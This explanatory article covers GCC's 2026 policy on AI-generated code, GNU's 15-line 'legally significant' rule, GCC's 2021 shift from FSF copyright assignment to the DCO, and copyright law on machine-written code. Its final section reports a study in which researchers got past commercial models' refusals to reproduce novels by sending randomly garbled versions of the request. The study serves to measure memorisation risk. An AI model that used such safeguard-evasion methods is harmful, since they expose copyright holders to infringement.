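# GNU's 15-line "legally significant" rule and GCC's 2026 policy on AI-generated code

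## GCC, the Free Software Foundation and the decision of July 2026

A compiler translates source code, the text programmers write, into machine code that a processor can run. The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) is a family of compilers for C, C++, Objective-C, Fortran, Ada, Go, D, Modula-2 and COBOL. Each language has its own "front end", which reads the source code. According to the GCC manual, the compilers share a common part that contains most of the optimisers, which make the resulting programs faster or smaller, and the "back ends", which produce machine code for different processors. Programmers use GCC to build much of the software on Linux systems, so a decision about what may go into it matters well beyond the project, as Rudra (2026) pointed out in *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly*.

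In July 2026 GCC adopted a rule on code from large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that generate text and code. The rule depends on whether a contribution is "legally significant", an older GNU term for one large and original enough for copyright to matter. To understand why a compiler project would sort AI output by copyright, it helps to know who runs GCC, how code gets into it and who owns that code afterwards.

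GCC began as the compiler for GNU, an operating system that Richard Stallman set out to write in the 1980s. GNU was to consist entirely of free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), a US non-profit that Stallman founded, supports the GNU Project and holds copyright in many GNU programs.

The FSF does not manage GCC from day to day. In 1998 the developers of egcs, a separate line of development that later became GCC, set up a steering committee to keep any one person, group or organisation from taking control. In April 1999 the FSF appointed that committee the official GNU maintainer of GCC, and it became the GCC Steering Committee. According to GCC, its members serve as individuals and represent communities of users, such as Fortran programmers or operating-system kernel developers, rather than their employers. The committee acts only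 when someone raises an issue, and it normally votes over two weeks. It decides on major additions, such as support for a new language, and reviews nominations for maintainers, who can accept or refuse changes to a part of the project. It leaves ordinary changes to the maintainers.

It is unclear how far GCC still belongs to GNU. In March 2021 the Steering Committee took Stallman's name off its web page. Writing on the committee's behalf, Edelsohn (2021) said in *Remove RMS from the GCC Steering Committee* that Stallman's role there had been ambiguous and that GCC had stayed aligned with the GNU Project. Two months later GCC (2021) described itself as a project that GNU had created but that had grown to operate autonomously. Yet under GCC's procedures, a new committee member needs the agreement of all the current members and of the head of the GNU Project (the "Chief GNUisance") or an assistant.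 The AI policy is also only partly independent of GNU. A working group led by the GCC developer Jonathan Wakely drafted it and the committee adopted it as GCC's own rule, but GCC expects to revise it as GNU's position develops.

### How a patch gets into GCC

Suppose a developer finds that one of GCC's optimisers makes a correct C program give wrong answers. She downloads the source code and writes a patch, a proposed set of changes to GCC's files. The GCC project then expects her to test it. Because most of the optimisers serve every language, she has to "bootstrap" the compiler, which means having GCC compile its own source code, and then run all the test suites. She typically runs the tests with and without the patch and compares the results to see whether the patch has broken anything. Where she can, she also adds a test case, here a small program that triggers the bug, so that the test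 suite will catch the bug if it returns.

She emails the patch to gcc-patches, a public mailing list, with an explanation of the bug and the fix, the test case, a change log entry and the names of the systems on which she ran the tests. GCC also takes proposals through its own website, which forwards them to the same list.

A maintainer now has to approve the patch. Under GCC's *Read-write Git access* rules, a few global reviewers can approve changes to any part of the compiler, while other maintainers can approve changes only in their own area, such as one language's front end or the support for one kind of processor. Patches sometimes get lost, so GCC suggests sending a reminder after two weeks without an answer.

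After a patch is approved, someone commits it, which means recording it in the project's repository with a message describing the change. GCC advises newcomers to ask someone else to do this for their first few patches. Later they can apply for write access, but they still need a maintainer's approval before committing most changes.

GCC has no technical barrier that stops developers with write access from committing to parts of the compiler where they have no authority. The project relies on people to follow the rules, and the Steering Committee can withdraw access from those who repeatedly commit without proper testing. A rule about LLM output also has to rely on people to follow it, because a reviewer sees the patch and the author's account of it but cannot directly see how the author wrote it.

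Before GCC can take a significant contribution, the contributor must also assign the copyright to the FSF or certify that they have the right to submit the code, but small changes need neither.

### Why it matters who owns the code

GCC is licensed under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which relies on copyright. Copyright gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. The GPL lets everyone else do these things, on conditions. A company that distributes a modified GCC must pass on the source code and the same freedoms it received. If it withholds the source code, it is distributing GCC without permission, which infringes copyright, and the copyright holder can sue.

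The mechanism does not work without copyright. If nobody owns a text, anyone can copy it without permission, and so without accepting any conditions.

That is why GNU has long cared about copyright paperwork. The GNU Project's *Copyright Papers* explains that the FSF has authority to act against GPL violations in packages whose copyright it holds; otherwise, legal action is up to the authors. Ownership also lets the FSF grant exceptions to the licence or move a package to a newer version of it. If a package had hundreds of separate owners, either step could mean finding people who changed jobs or email addresses years ago.

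Contributors to GNU software have met three kinds of legal document.

A copyright assignment is a contract in which a contributor, or the contributor's employer, gives the FSF the copyright to a change. The FSF can then enforce the GPL for that code. One assignment can cover a single change or all the contributor's future changes to the program.

A copyright disclaimer is a signed statement in which a contributor gives up copyright in a change and puts it in the public domain. The FSF can use the code but cannot enforce the GPL for it. An employer's disclaimer is a different document in which a company confirms that it has no claim on something an employee wrote.

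The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), first used by the Linux kernel project, is a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The contributor makes it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line to the patch, with a name by which others can identify and reach them. Signing off leaves the copyright with its existing holder.

Under the certificate in GCC's *Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO) Sign-off*, a person always vouches for where the code came from. A contributor may certify code they wrote alone, a patch that builds on earlier work under a suitable open-source licence, or a patch that another person certified and passed on.

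GNU requires copyright papers, meaning assignments or disclaimers, for legally significant changes to packages that the FSF owns. GCC followed that system until June 2021, when the Steering Committee began to accept code with or without an assignment. That month GCC also replaced the public-domain disclaimer option on its page for contributors with the DCO. As a result, the FSF now holds the copyright in the code that contributors have assigned to it, and individuals or their employers hold the copyright in much of the rest. GCC is still licensed under version 3 of the GPL, and a copyright owner can act against a violation that involves their own code.

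LLM output is hard to contribute under either arrangement. US copyright law protects only human-authored work, so there may be no copyright to assign in code that a model wrote. Under the DCO, contributors must certify that they have the right to submit text whose origin they may not know. In April, a message on the GCC mailing list (2026) described a draft policy that would have refused all AI-generated code on the grounds that its legal status was unclear, it was not copyrightable and it did not meet GCC's legal prerequisites.

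If one patch in a GPL program has no human author, the rest of the program keeps its copyright and its licence. The FSF loses control only over that patch, which a company could copy into a closed product without anyone having a copyright claim. The blog post *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) argues that such a contribution undermines the whole chain of GPL enforcement. That claim is too strong for a single patch. GNU already accepts disclaimers, even for large changes, from contributors who are reluctant to sign an assignment, and disclaimed code has no owner either. The loss grows with the share of the program that has no owner, which helps to explain why GNU prefers assignments for larger changes and why a project might worry about large numbers of LLM patches.

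A disclaimer is stronger, though, when the person signing it wrote the code and so has rights to give up. A contributor who submits a model's output can sign the same disclaimer without being able to say whether any rights exist or whether they belong to somebody else.

### What GCC decided, and two misreadings

The Steering Committee announced GCC's *AI Policy* on 29 July 2026. For the time being, GCC declines any legally significant contribution that contains or derives from LLM-generated content. Maintainers may accept such contributions below that threshold if they meet the usual requirements and their origin is clearly marked. Maintainers may also accept LLM-generated test cases, even legally significant ones. GCC is to review the policy by the start of 2027.

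GCC's policy doesn't define "legally significant" or give a number of lines, but some of the coverage added one. Rudra wrote that GCC means around 15 lines, as GNU's guide for maintainers does, and described this as the point where copyright applies. The figure comes from *Legally Significant Changes*, a section of the GNU Project's guide. There it is a rule of thumb for the size above which a maintainer needs copyright papers, and US copyright law has no 15-line test.

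It is still reasonable to read the policy in GNU's sense, because GCC is a GNU package and the phrase is GNU's own. Other reporters, however, did not use the 15-line figure. On a Russian-language site for Linux users, unclestephen (2026), in *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями*, explained the phrase as covering passages independent and original enough that copyright might extend to them. The two readings usually agree, but a dense and inventive function of ten lines falls below GNU's figure and might well be original enough for copyright. The policy lets maintainers accept legally insignificant LLM output but does not require them to, so they can refuse even a short patch.

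The decision restricts what enters GCC's code and does not ban developers from using AI, though a headline may give that impression. The developer with the faulty optimiser may ask an LLM to explain how that part of GCC works, help her find the bug or review her patch before she mails it, as long as none of the output ends up in what she submits. Borisov made the same distinction in *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code* and noted that the restriction is harder to get around than it may seem. If she takes a substantial fix from the model, renames the variables and rewrites some of the lines, her patch still derives from LLM output, and GCC will decline it.

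## How GNU's 15-line rule works, and what GCC kept of it after 2021

When someone sends a patch to a GNU package that the FSF owns, the maintainer uses the 15-line rule to decide whether to install it straight away or ask for signed papers first. The rule takes up about a page of GNU's guide for maintainers, and most of that page is about what to count.

### What counts towards the 15 lines

According to the GNU Project, the FSF needs papers once a person has contributed more than "around 15 lines" of code or text, while a change of "less than 15 or so" is not legally significant. Neither description covers a change of exactly 15 lines, and GNU developers have interpreted the limit differently. GNU Emacs' *Copyright Assignment*, a page in the manual of GNU's text editor, puts the limit at roughly "fewer than 15 lines", so a 15-line change would need an assignment. Its example of how contributions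 add up is three patches of five lines each, which total exactly 15 and so don't clarify the limit. Cournoyer (2023), in *documentation on copyright headers?*, told fellow developers of Guix, GNU's package manager, that GNU's guide exempts changes of 15 lines or less. The disagreement hardly matters in practice, because the words "around" and "or so" mean that a maintainer who accepts a plain 16-line change without papers has not clearly broken the rule.

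The limit applies to a person's total contribution, not to each patch. For example, a newcomer might send three small fixes to an FSF-owned package over two years and, in between, rename a variable throughout the program.

| Contribution | Lines in the patch | Her total | What the maintainer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fix | 6 | 6 | Installs it |
| Second fix | 5 | 11 | Installs it |
| Renamed variable | 300 | 11 | Installs it |
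| Third fix | 7 | 18 | Gets papers for all three fixes, then installs it |

No single fix comes near 15 lines, but the third takes her total past the limit, and the maintainer now needs papers for all 18 lines before installing the last seven. If she won't sign, the maintainer can leave out the third fix and her total stays at 11. Counting the total makes sense if the worry is that someone who has no agreement with the FSF might own part of the program, since the 18 lines are hers whether she sent them in one afternoon or over two years.

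The rename adds nothing to her total because the guide exempts a regular series of repeated changes, however many places they affect. Emacs developers have been similarly lenient with other routine code. In 2013 one of them, Dmitry Gutov, was reluctant to ask for copyright papers for two simple patches that together exceeded 15 lines. Morris (2013), in *Any exceptions for the 15-line rule?*, thought it fair to call the patches tiny as long as their author had sent nothing else. He wrote that the 15 lines were "not totally literal", but he also told Gutov not to treat the papers as something daunting. Zaretskii (2019), in *What is the max lines of code I can accept from someone*, advised another developer not to count empty lines or trivial reshuffling of existing code.

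These habits fit the guide's wording, which counts only lines that are "legally significant for copyright purposes", but they all loosen the limit. The guide has no matching provision that tightens it for a short but highly inventive patch, so a maintainer who goes only by the line count will accept one.

Ideas and bug reports don't count toward the 15 lines. Someone who explains in an email how to fix a bug adds nothing to their total, even if the fix would have been impossible without them. GNU still wants maintainers to credit such people, but in words that make clear they wrote no code, such as the heading "Ideas by:". Otherwise a later maintainer who found the name in a file might have to track the person down and ask what they did.

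The total also depends on good records. Under the guide, a maintainer who installs a small patch without papers should write "(tiny change)" after the author's name in the change log. Before installing that person's next patch, the maintainer searches the log and adds up the earlier changes. Stallman (2002), in *Installing patches without getting legal papers*, told Emacs developers that the mark's purpose was to keep track of changes for which the project had no papers. He objected when someone put it on a patch by Luc Teirlinck, who had signed papers, because papers cover all of a person's changes, big or small.

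### What signing involves

Once a contributor passes the limit, the maintainer checks a list of signed papers on a GNU server to see whether she has already signed. If she hasn't, the maintainer asks whether she would assign or disclaim the copyright, and sends her a standard form, which maintainers must not reword.

The GNU Project wants an assignment for a large change but suggests a disclaimer for "medium to small" ones, so the newcomer with 18 lines would normally get the disclaimer. It is less demanding, but according to the GNU Emacs manual, she would have to sign another one for each new change, and an email declaring her code to be in the public domain would not be enough. Someone who expects to keep contributing is better off assigning all future changes at once.

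She then emails the form to the FSF, which should reply within five business days with the document to sign. People who live in the United States or Italy can sign an assignment digitally. Everyone else prints and signs it, then returns it as a scan or by post. The maintainer can install the patch only after the FSF has received the papers and signed them too. The procedure used to be slower. In *Information For Maintainers of GNU Software*, Stallman (2006) estimated that it took about two weeks if the contributor signed at once, mostly spent waiting for letters.

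The employer can be a bigger obstacle than the form, because a company often owns what its programmers write as part of their jobs, and a programmer cannot assign a copyright that belongs to someone else. GNU may ask for a disclaimer from the employer, though a copy of the employment contract is often enough if it shows that the company could not claim the work. If the company does claim the work, and there is no clear basis for calling the claim invalid, GNU accepts the claim and the company has to sign the assignment itself, as many have done.

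The FSF wants the papers so that it can enforce the GPL and be sure of its legal right to distribute the package. The employer's signature mostly serves the second purpose, since a company that never agreed to a contribution could later object to it.

A GNU program's author can also keep the copyright instead of giving it to the FSF, and then none of this applies. The author generally makes that choice when the program joins GNU.

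### Where the number came from

GNU used the figure of 15 lines before the rule existed, but for a different purpose. The December 2000 version of the GNU Project's *Information for maintainers of GNU software* asked maintainers to keep a file called AUTHORS, recording who had written which parts of a program. They could leave out anyone who had contributed only a few lines, "less than 15", of minor changes, as long as they remembered that minor changes could add up. A separate section already required papers for "significant changes" but did not define "significant".

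That gap came up two years later on the Emacs developers' mailing list. In October 2002 someone asked how many lines made a change "tiny", and Stallman referred people to the guide. Juanma Barranquero couldn't find an answer there, though he remembered Stallman once mentioning fewer than ten lines or so. On 4 November Stallman (2002) agreed that the criterion was missing, promised to write a section about it and put the limit at "up to 10 or 15 lines". The guide's current example of the "(tiny change)" mark has the same date, so he may well have started on the section that day.

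Stallman had not settled on 15 lines when he wrote *Years in copyright notices* (Stallman, 2004), which gave the threshold for legal papers as 10 lines of new code and then, in the next sentence, as "10 to 15". By March 2006 the guide had a section on legally significant changes, worded almost as it is today, with the limit at "around 15 lines". Fifteen lines therefore became the written test for copyright papers sometime between November 2002 and March 2006.

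None of these texts gives a reason for the 15-line threshold. In 2007 the programmer Randal Schwartz asked whether the FSF's lawyers had found that the law ignores such small contributions, or whether ignoring them was just FSF policy. In *Squeak license situation*, the GNU developer Bonzini (2007) replied that he didn't know. He did explain that the FSF cared about contributors' copyright because it wanted to be free to raise the minimum version of the GPL without infringing anyone's rights. That is a reason to have a threshold, but not to set it at 15 lines.

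The figure looks more like a convention than a legal finding, since Stallman moved between 10 and 15. The 2000 guide mentions legal advice where it says maintainers should limit the outside code they bundle without papers, because "our lawyers have told us to", but not where it gives the number 15. A lawyer may still have approved the figure privately.

### Nine lines in court

The guide's exemptions follow copyright law quite closely. The guide exempts ideas, which the US Copyright Act leaves unprotected, along with methods of operation. Copyright also requires some creativity, and making the same replacement 300 times involves little creativity.

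The 15-line threshold has no statutory basis, since no statute sets a minimum length for copyright. A court decides whether a text has copyright by asking whether it is original. Since the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Feist v. Rural*, that has meant that the author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. If somebody copied part of a protected work, the court may also ask whether the copying was too trivial to matter, or "de minimis".

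The nine-line function rangeCheck became a test of how short copied code can be and still infringe copyright. It was part of Java, Oracle's programming platform, and it checks whether a requested range of positions fits inside an array, a kind of list. The same nine lines appeared in Google's Android, and Oracle sued over them and a great deal of other code. According to Justia's *Oracle Am., Inc. v. Google Inc* (2014), the jury found that Google had infringed Oracle's copyright in rangeCheck, but not in eight security files that Google had obtained by decompiling (turning machine code back into source code).

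Google argued at trial and on appeal that the nine lines of rangeCheck were insignificant, in both quantity and quality, compared with the whole of that version of Java, which it said was the right comparison. Oracle answered that the courts whose law governed the case recognised no defence of trivial copying, and that the judgment should stand even if they did.

In *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2014), the Federal Circuit left the rangeCheck verdict in place. It also upheld the trial judge's decision to overrule the jury on the eight decompiled files. The judge had reasoned that Google admitted copying the files and that no reasonable jury could have found the copying trivial. The Supreme Court ruled for Google in the wider dispute in 2021, but that ruling concerned Java's programming interfaces, not rangeCheck.

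rangeCheck is nine lines long, well under GNU's limit. If a stranger had sent it to Emacs as a first patch, the maintainer could have installed it as a tiny change without asking for a signature.

The case doesn't show that nine lines are always enough for copyright protection. By upholding the verdict, the appeals court decided only that a reasonable jury could have reached it. Oracle's function was also part of a much larger work, and the parties argued over how much of that work Google had taken. Someone whose whole contribution is nine lines would have to show that those lines are original by themselves, but anyone who copied them all could hardly argue that they had taken only a small part.

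As Google (2014) complained in its petition to the Supreme Court, the Federal Circuit had also held that copyright protects every element of an original program if the author could have expressed the idea in more than one way. That test doesn't depend on length, so it can protect short code. There may be only one sensible way to correct a single wrong number, but most nine-line functions could have been written differently.

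So the guide is too confident in stating that a change of a few lines "is not legally significant for copyright". The rule is easier to defend as a way of running a project, because someone who sends nine lines to Emacs wants Emacs to use them, whereas Oracle never offered rangeCheck to Google. If the contributor changed her mind, another developer could probably replace the lines in an afternoon.

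A fixed line count also saves maintainers from having to decide legal questions. In the GCC mailing list's *Files in gcc/ with no copyright notice* (2003), one developer thought it pointless to put copyright notices on files of about five lines, which probably had no copyright anyway. Another replied by citing a neighbouring rule in the guide, under which any file of more than ten lines needs a notice. He understood this to mean that maintainers shouldn't try to make such legal judgements themselves. The 15-line limit has the same advantage, because programmers can count lines reliably but few could say whether a given function is original enough for copyright.

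### Why GCC stopped insisting on assignment

The argument within GCC over copyright assignment papers went back at least to 2010. In the GCC mailing list's *Why not contribute?* (2010), Alfred Szmidt, a GNU developer, called assignments necessary to keep GCC "legally safe". Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, asked why, when plenty of well-known projects seemed safe without them. He wrote that assigning copyright was very different from being sure that a developer had the right to contribute the code.

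An assignment is meant to do both jobs, while the DCO does only the second. When the Steering Committee began accepting the DCO on 1 June 2021, it in effect took Corbet's side. GCC's only explanation in the announcement was that the change was consistent with the practice of other major free software projects, such as the Linux kernel.

When Jose Marchesi, who worked at Oracle, asked for a fuller reason on GCC's mailing list, Jonathan Wakely answered that developers were already writing new features for libstdc++, GCC's C++ library, away from GCC's own site to avoid copyright assignment to the FSF, and that other contributors wanted to do the same. He himself did not want to work on a project that required it, even if his own contributions would be exempt. In *FSF Drops Assignment Requirement for GCC*, Meeker (2021), an open-source lawyer, welcomed the change. She wrote that various contributors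 had refused to sign over the years, and that assignments had gone from fairly common to quite rare in open-source projects generally.

The FSF's reputation probably also played a part. Mark Wielaard, who opposed the decision, wrote that he understood why people no longer wanted to assign copyright to the FSF after its board's recent decisions. Stallman had returned to the board in March.

### Who objected, and what they feared losing

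Many objections were about how the committee had acted. It had held no public discussion, and several people asked why. Szmidt argued that the authority to make the change belonged to the head of the GNU Project and the FSF's lawyers, not the committee. Marchesi asked the committee to suspend the change because he would now have to involve his managers and probably Oracle's lawyers. Paul Koning looked for the new policy on GCC's website and found the old one. *gcc-wwwdocs branch master updated* (Merrill, 2021) published the new wording on 2 June. The change was dated 18 May, two weeks before the announcement, so a draft already existed. The critics' complaint about the process was fair, and nobody in the thread pointed to an earlier public debate.

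Wielaard's main worry was enforcement. With the FSF as the only owner, a company could ask it whether they were complying with the GPL, and a user who couldn't get the source code could complain to it. With many owners, the company might have to talk to each of them, and the user would need enough of them to act. He suggested that if people no longer trusted the FSF, GCC could find another organisation to hold the copyright, such as the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that helps free software projects enforce their licences. Daniel Takamori replied for the Conservancy that it could support GCC's developers under either arrangement.

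Other critics worried about future licence changes, for which GCC might now need every owner's consent. Maciej Rozycki cited QEMU, a program that emulates other computers. When it changed licences, its developers had to remove and rewrite some code because the code's owner had died.

Jason Merrill, a GCC developer, replied that GCC's licence is version 3 of the GPL "or later", so the project could move to a version 4 without anyone's permission. Paul Smith thought this was only partly true. Anyone could redistribute GCC under version 4, but the project could not withdraw version 3 unless all the owners agreed. It might want to do that if a court struck down an important part of version 3. Szmidt added the more everyday problem that GCC's manual has a different licence from its code, and only the owner can allow text to move between the two. GCC did give up an easy way to make such changes,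 but Merrill's answer to this kind of objection was that it hardly ever needed to make them. As far as he knew, GCC had asked the FSF to relicense only one thing since moving to version 3, some strings of documentation.

Giacomo Tesio feared "copyright trolls", people who contribute code and later sue companies in the hope of a settlement, as some Linux contributors had done. He wanted GCC to keep unassigned code out until its next major version, so that users would have warning. Jakub Jelinek refused to prepare a special release, which would have taken weeks of work. He also pointed out that GCC hadn't had a single owner for decades, since its source already contained code belonging to AMD, Intel and Go's developers, among others. Merrill thought the danger much smaller than for Linux, because version 3 of the GPL gives violators time to comply, and because the companies that redistribute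 GCC are mostly software companies used to supplying source code.

Eben Moglen, a lawyer who had earlier represented the FSF, came to a similar conclusion in his independent opinion, *GCC Drops Requirement of Copyright Assignment to FSF* (Moglen, 2021). He wrote that nothing would change for anyone who used, modified or redistributed GCC. The FSF would remain the main copyright holder for a long time, but the committee and its lawyers would now have to take other owners into account.

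A week after the announcement, Wakely listed seven changes that GCC had already accepted under the DCO. One came from a newcomer with no FSF assignment, who had made a C++ operation called `std::any_cast` five to ten times faster. GCC accepted the patch within 24 hours, while the FSF could have taken five business days just to answer the assignment form. Wakely supported the policy change and chose the example, but it does show how the old procedure could delay a patch.

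Contributors can still assign their copyright to the FSF. GCC recommends this to those who want to publish only under an anonymous pseudonym, since the FSF can keep their real name private, and to those who need an explicit disclaimer from their employer. In the 2024 Sourceware thread *Legal assignment forms for GCC*, a new contributor, Robert Dubner, asked for forms to cover all his future changes, along with an employer's disclaimer.

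### What was left for the threshold to do

GCC kept its exemption for small changes. Before June 2021, the contribution page allowed them without a disclaimer or an assignment on file. Since then, it has allowed GCC to accept them "without copyright assignment or DCO certification". Neither version includes a line limit or a rule for adding up one person's patches. Maintainers have to use GNU's guide to find a limit or to decide whether three small patches count as a large one.

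GCC's two pages on the subject are also slightly inconsistent. On its DCO page, GCC requires a sign-off for every contribution, however small, unless an assignment or the project's list of certified developers covers it. A cautious newcomer will sign off everything. Git, the program GCC uses to track changes, can add the sign-off line automatically.

In the same 2021 change, Merrill removed the provisions in GCC's mission statement under which the FSF held the copyright in the compilers and was responsible for all legal relationships with contributors and users. Patches must now be legally acceptable for redistribution under the licence that applies to them, rather than for inclusion in the GNU Project.

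The threshold mattered much less after June 2021. Before then, contributors who exceeded it might have to fill in forms, talk to their employer and wait for the FSF. After that, a sign-off was enough. Patch length made no difference to the paperwork for developers who had signed an assignment or added their names to the list that certifies all their future commits. The exemption still helped when the occasional outsider sent a short fix and forgot to sign off, because a maintainer could install it without writing back to ask for a sign-off.

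In July 2026 GCC made the threshold much more important. Outside the test suite, GCC will not accept a patch with LLM output that exceeds the threshold, whatever the contributor signs.

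## What copyright law says about code written by a language model

A project like GCC has three copyright-related reasons to hesitate over a patch written by a language model, even if the contributor will sign whatever the project requires. The code may have no copyright owner, in which case the GPL can't be enforced on it. It may reproduce someone else's protected code, which GCC would have no right to distribute. And the contributor may know too little about the code's origin to certify it honestly.

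Copied code is a greater legal risk to GCC than code that nobody owns. Anyone can safely distribute a function with no owner, but a function copied without permission could make everyone who distributes GCC an infringer. A single patch can contain both kinds of code. For example, of 40 generated lines, 30 might have no owner and ten might belong to a company that never agreed to the GPL.

### Can code without a human author have an owner?

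In the leading American case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in an image generated by the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built. He listed the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused because no human being had created the image. A federal district court agreed in 2023, describing human authorship as "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025.

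The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the judges looked at what its other provisions imply about authors. Authors own the copyright in a work from the moment they create it. The copyright normally lasts for their lifetime plus 70 years, and their widows, widowers and children inherit some of their rights. Machines have no lifetimes or heirs, and the Act treats them as tools wherever it mentions them. The judges didn't make any of these points a test for authorship, noting that married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books when the law stopped them from owning the copyright. The judges relied on the Act as a whole and on the Copyright Office's practice of requiring a human author, which was in its written rules by 1973.

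Under the Copyright Act, a transfer of copyright needs a document signed by the owner, and a model can't sign one. Thaler also argued that he owned the image as an employer owns an employee's work. The district court answered that this rule applies only if a copyright exists, and the image never had one. By the same logic, a programmer who signs an FSF assignment for purely machine-made code transfers no copyright, and her employer has none to disclaim.

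On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Such a refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing it. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026), the Court can still consider human authorship in a later case.

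It is settled for now that the Copyright Office will not register a work if the applicant says a machine made it entirely by itself. Thaler's case decided less than people often assume. He had insisted to the Office that his image lacked traditional human authorship. He argued only in court that he was the author because he had built and directed the machine, and the D.C. Circuit refused to consider an argument he had not made to the Office. It therefore didn't decide what happens when a developer spends an afternoon steering a model towards a particular fix.

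### How much does the developer have to do?

The U.S. Copyright Office had addressed that question two months earlier in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which drew on more than 10,000 public comments. About half of them discussed whether AI output can be copyrighted. Nearly all of those commenters agreed that wholly generated material can't be, but they disagreed about work to which a person had contributed.

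The Copyright Office concluded that people keep their copyright when they use AI to assist their own creativity, but that writing prompts is not enough to make someone the author of the output. It reasoned, as quoted in HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025), that prompts act as instructions that convey unprotected ideas, and that users don't control how the system turns those ideas into a finished work.

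The same reasoning fits programming well. A developer who asks for a function that merges overlapping ranges supplies an idea. The model then chooses the names, the structure and the order of the tests, and copyright would protect those choices only if a person had made them.

Generating several outputs and picking the best one doesn't earn copyright protection either, because the U.S. Copyright Office did not regard that choice as a creative act, according to Mondaq's *Copyrightability of AI Outputs*. But the Office accepted that a drawing made by hand and then altered by AI stays protected as far as the human expression in it is still perceptible. Copyright can also protect creative changes that a person makes to a model's output, according to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025).

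If those conclusions carry over to code, the developer with the faulty optimiser could end up in any of these positions:

| What she does | What she could assign to the FSF |
|---|---|
| Asks a model for a fix and submits the output | Probably nothing |
| Generates five fixes and submits the best one | Probably nothing |
| Generates a fix and creatively rewrites part of it | Her rewriting, but not the rest |
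| Writes a fix and has a model tidy it | Whatever remains recognisable as her writing |
| Has a model explain the bug, then writes the fix | All of it, if the fix is original |

The two mixed cases are awkward for a compiler project because the Office decides them individually, based on what the person contributed, and a finished patch doesn't show that. A prompt can also contain expression as well as ideas. If a developer pastes her own half-written function into the prompt, she may have copyright in whatever part of it survives in the output.

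The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the technology generally available in January 2025. Coding tools have changed a good deal since then, mostly in ways that strengthen the conclusion. An agent that takes a bug report and returns a tested patch gives its user less control over how the code is written than a chatbot did.

The Office's opinion doesn't bind the courts, and a federal court in Colorado could interpret the Copyright Act for itself in a dispute over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. Jason Allen made the picture with Midjourney, an image generator, and it won him an art prize at a state fair, but the Office refused to register it. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, Allen asked the court to rule in his favour on 25 August 2025. He compared using AI to using a camera, and the Office replied that he was claiming expression that Midjourney had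 created, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The government asked for judgment in its own favour on 16 January 2026, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*.

The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. A ruling for Allen would suggest that a programmer who prompts carefully enough can own the copyright in the resulting code, and so can assign it. If Allen loses, a court will have backed the Office's position on prompts, though only a trial court.

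However Allen is decided, owners of GPL code have a practical reason to track which parts a model wrote. American authors own their copyright without registering it, but they generally have to register before they can sue. Since March 2023 the Copyright Office has expected applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. To sue over a recent version of GCC, the FSF would need to know what to disclose.

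Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works that have no human author. It treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author and gives them 50 years of protection. A generated patch could therefore have a copyright owner in Britain but none in the United States, though the Act leaves unclear whether that owner would be the developer who wrote the prompt or the company that built the model. In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation that raised the possibility of abolishing this protection.

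The Beijing Internet Court decided in November 2023 that a man owned the copyright in a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow the ruling. Allen is making a similar argument in Colorado.

The British and Chinese approaches do little to help enforce the GPL in the United States. Copyright is national, so anyone in the United States can freely copy code that has no owner under American law, even if a British or Chinese court would protect it.

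### Do models reproduce what they learned from?

Language models can reproduce long stretches of their training text, although the most striking measurements come from books rather than code. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and told it to continue exactly as the original did. If one unbroken run of words in the reply matched at least 60% of the short passage they were looking for, they kept asking for more until the model refused or reached the end, or until they had made a fixed number of requests. They then measured how much of the book the model had reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word stretches.

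Gemini and Grok complied with the plain request and returned 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, respectively. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused it, so the researchers sent randomly garbled versions of the instruction, with letters swapped or words out of order, until one worked. This took 258 attempts for Claude, which then produced 95.8% of the novel, and 5,179 for GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter and returned 4%.

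These were the best runs. The researchers mainly chose books that earlier work had found to be heavily memorised, and they used the settings that extracted the most from each model. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. Asking a model to reproduce a novel is also different from asking it to fix a compiler. The results are good evidence that commercial models store long protected texts and that their safeguards can fail to prevent extraction, but they don't measure how often an ordinary request for code returns a copy.

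Memorisation also depends heavily on the text and the model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had memorised little of some books, but two of the largest, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, seemed to have memorised most of several books and all of a few.

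Searching only for exact matches misses near copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counted versions that differed from the original by up to five small edits. For one passage, it measured no chance of an exact copy but an 86% chance of a near copy. The same could easily happen with code. A model might reproduce a function with two variables renamed, and a simple text search would miss it even though it would be no less a copy.

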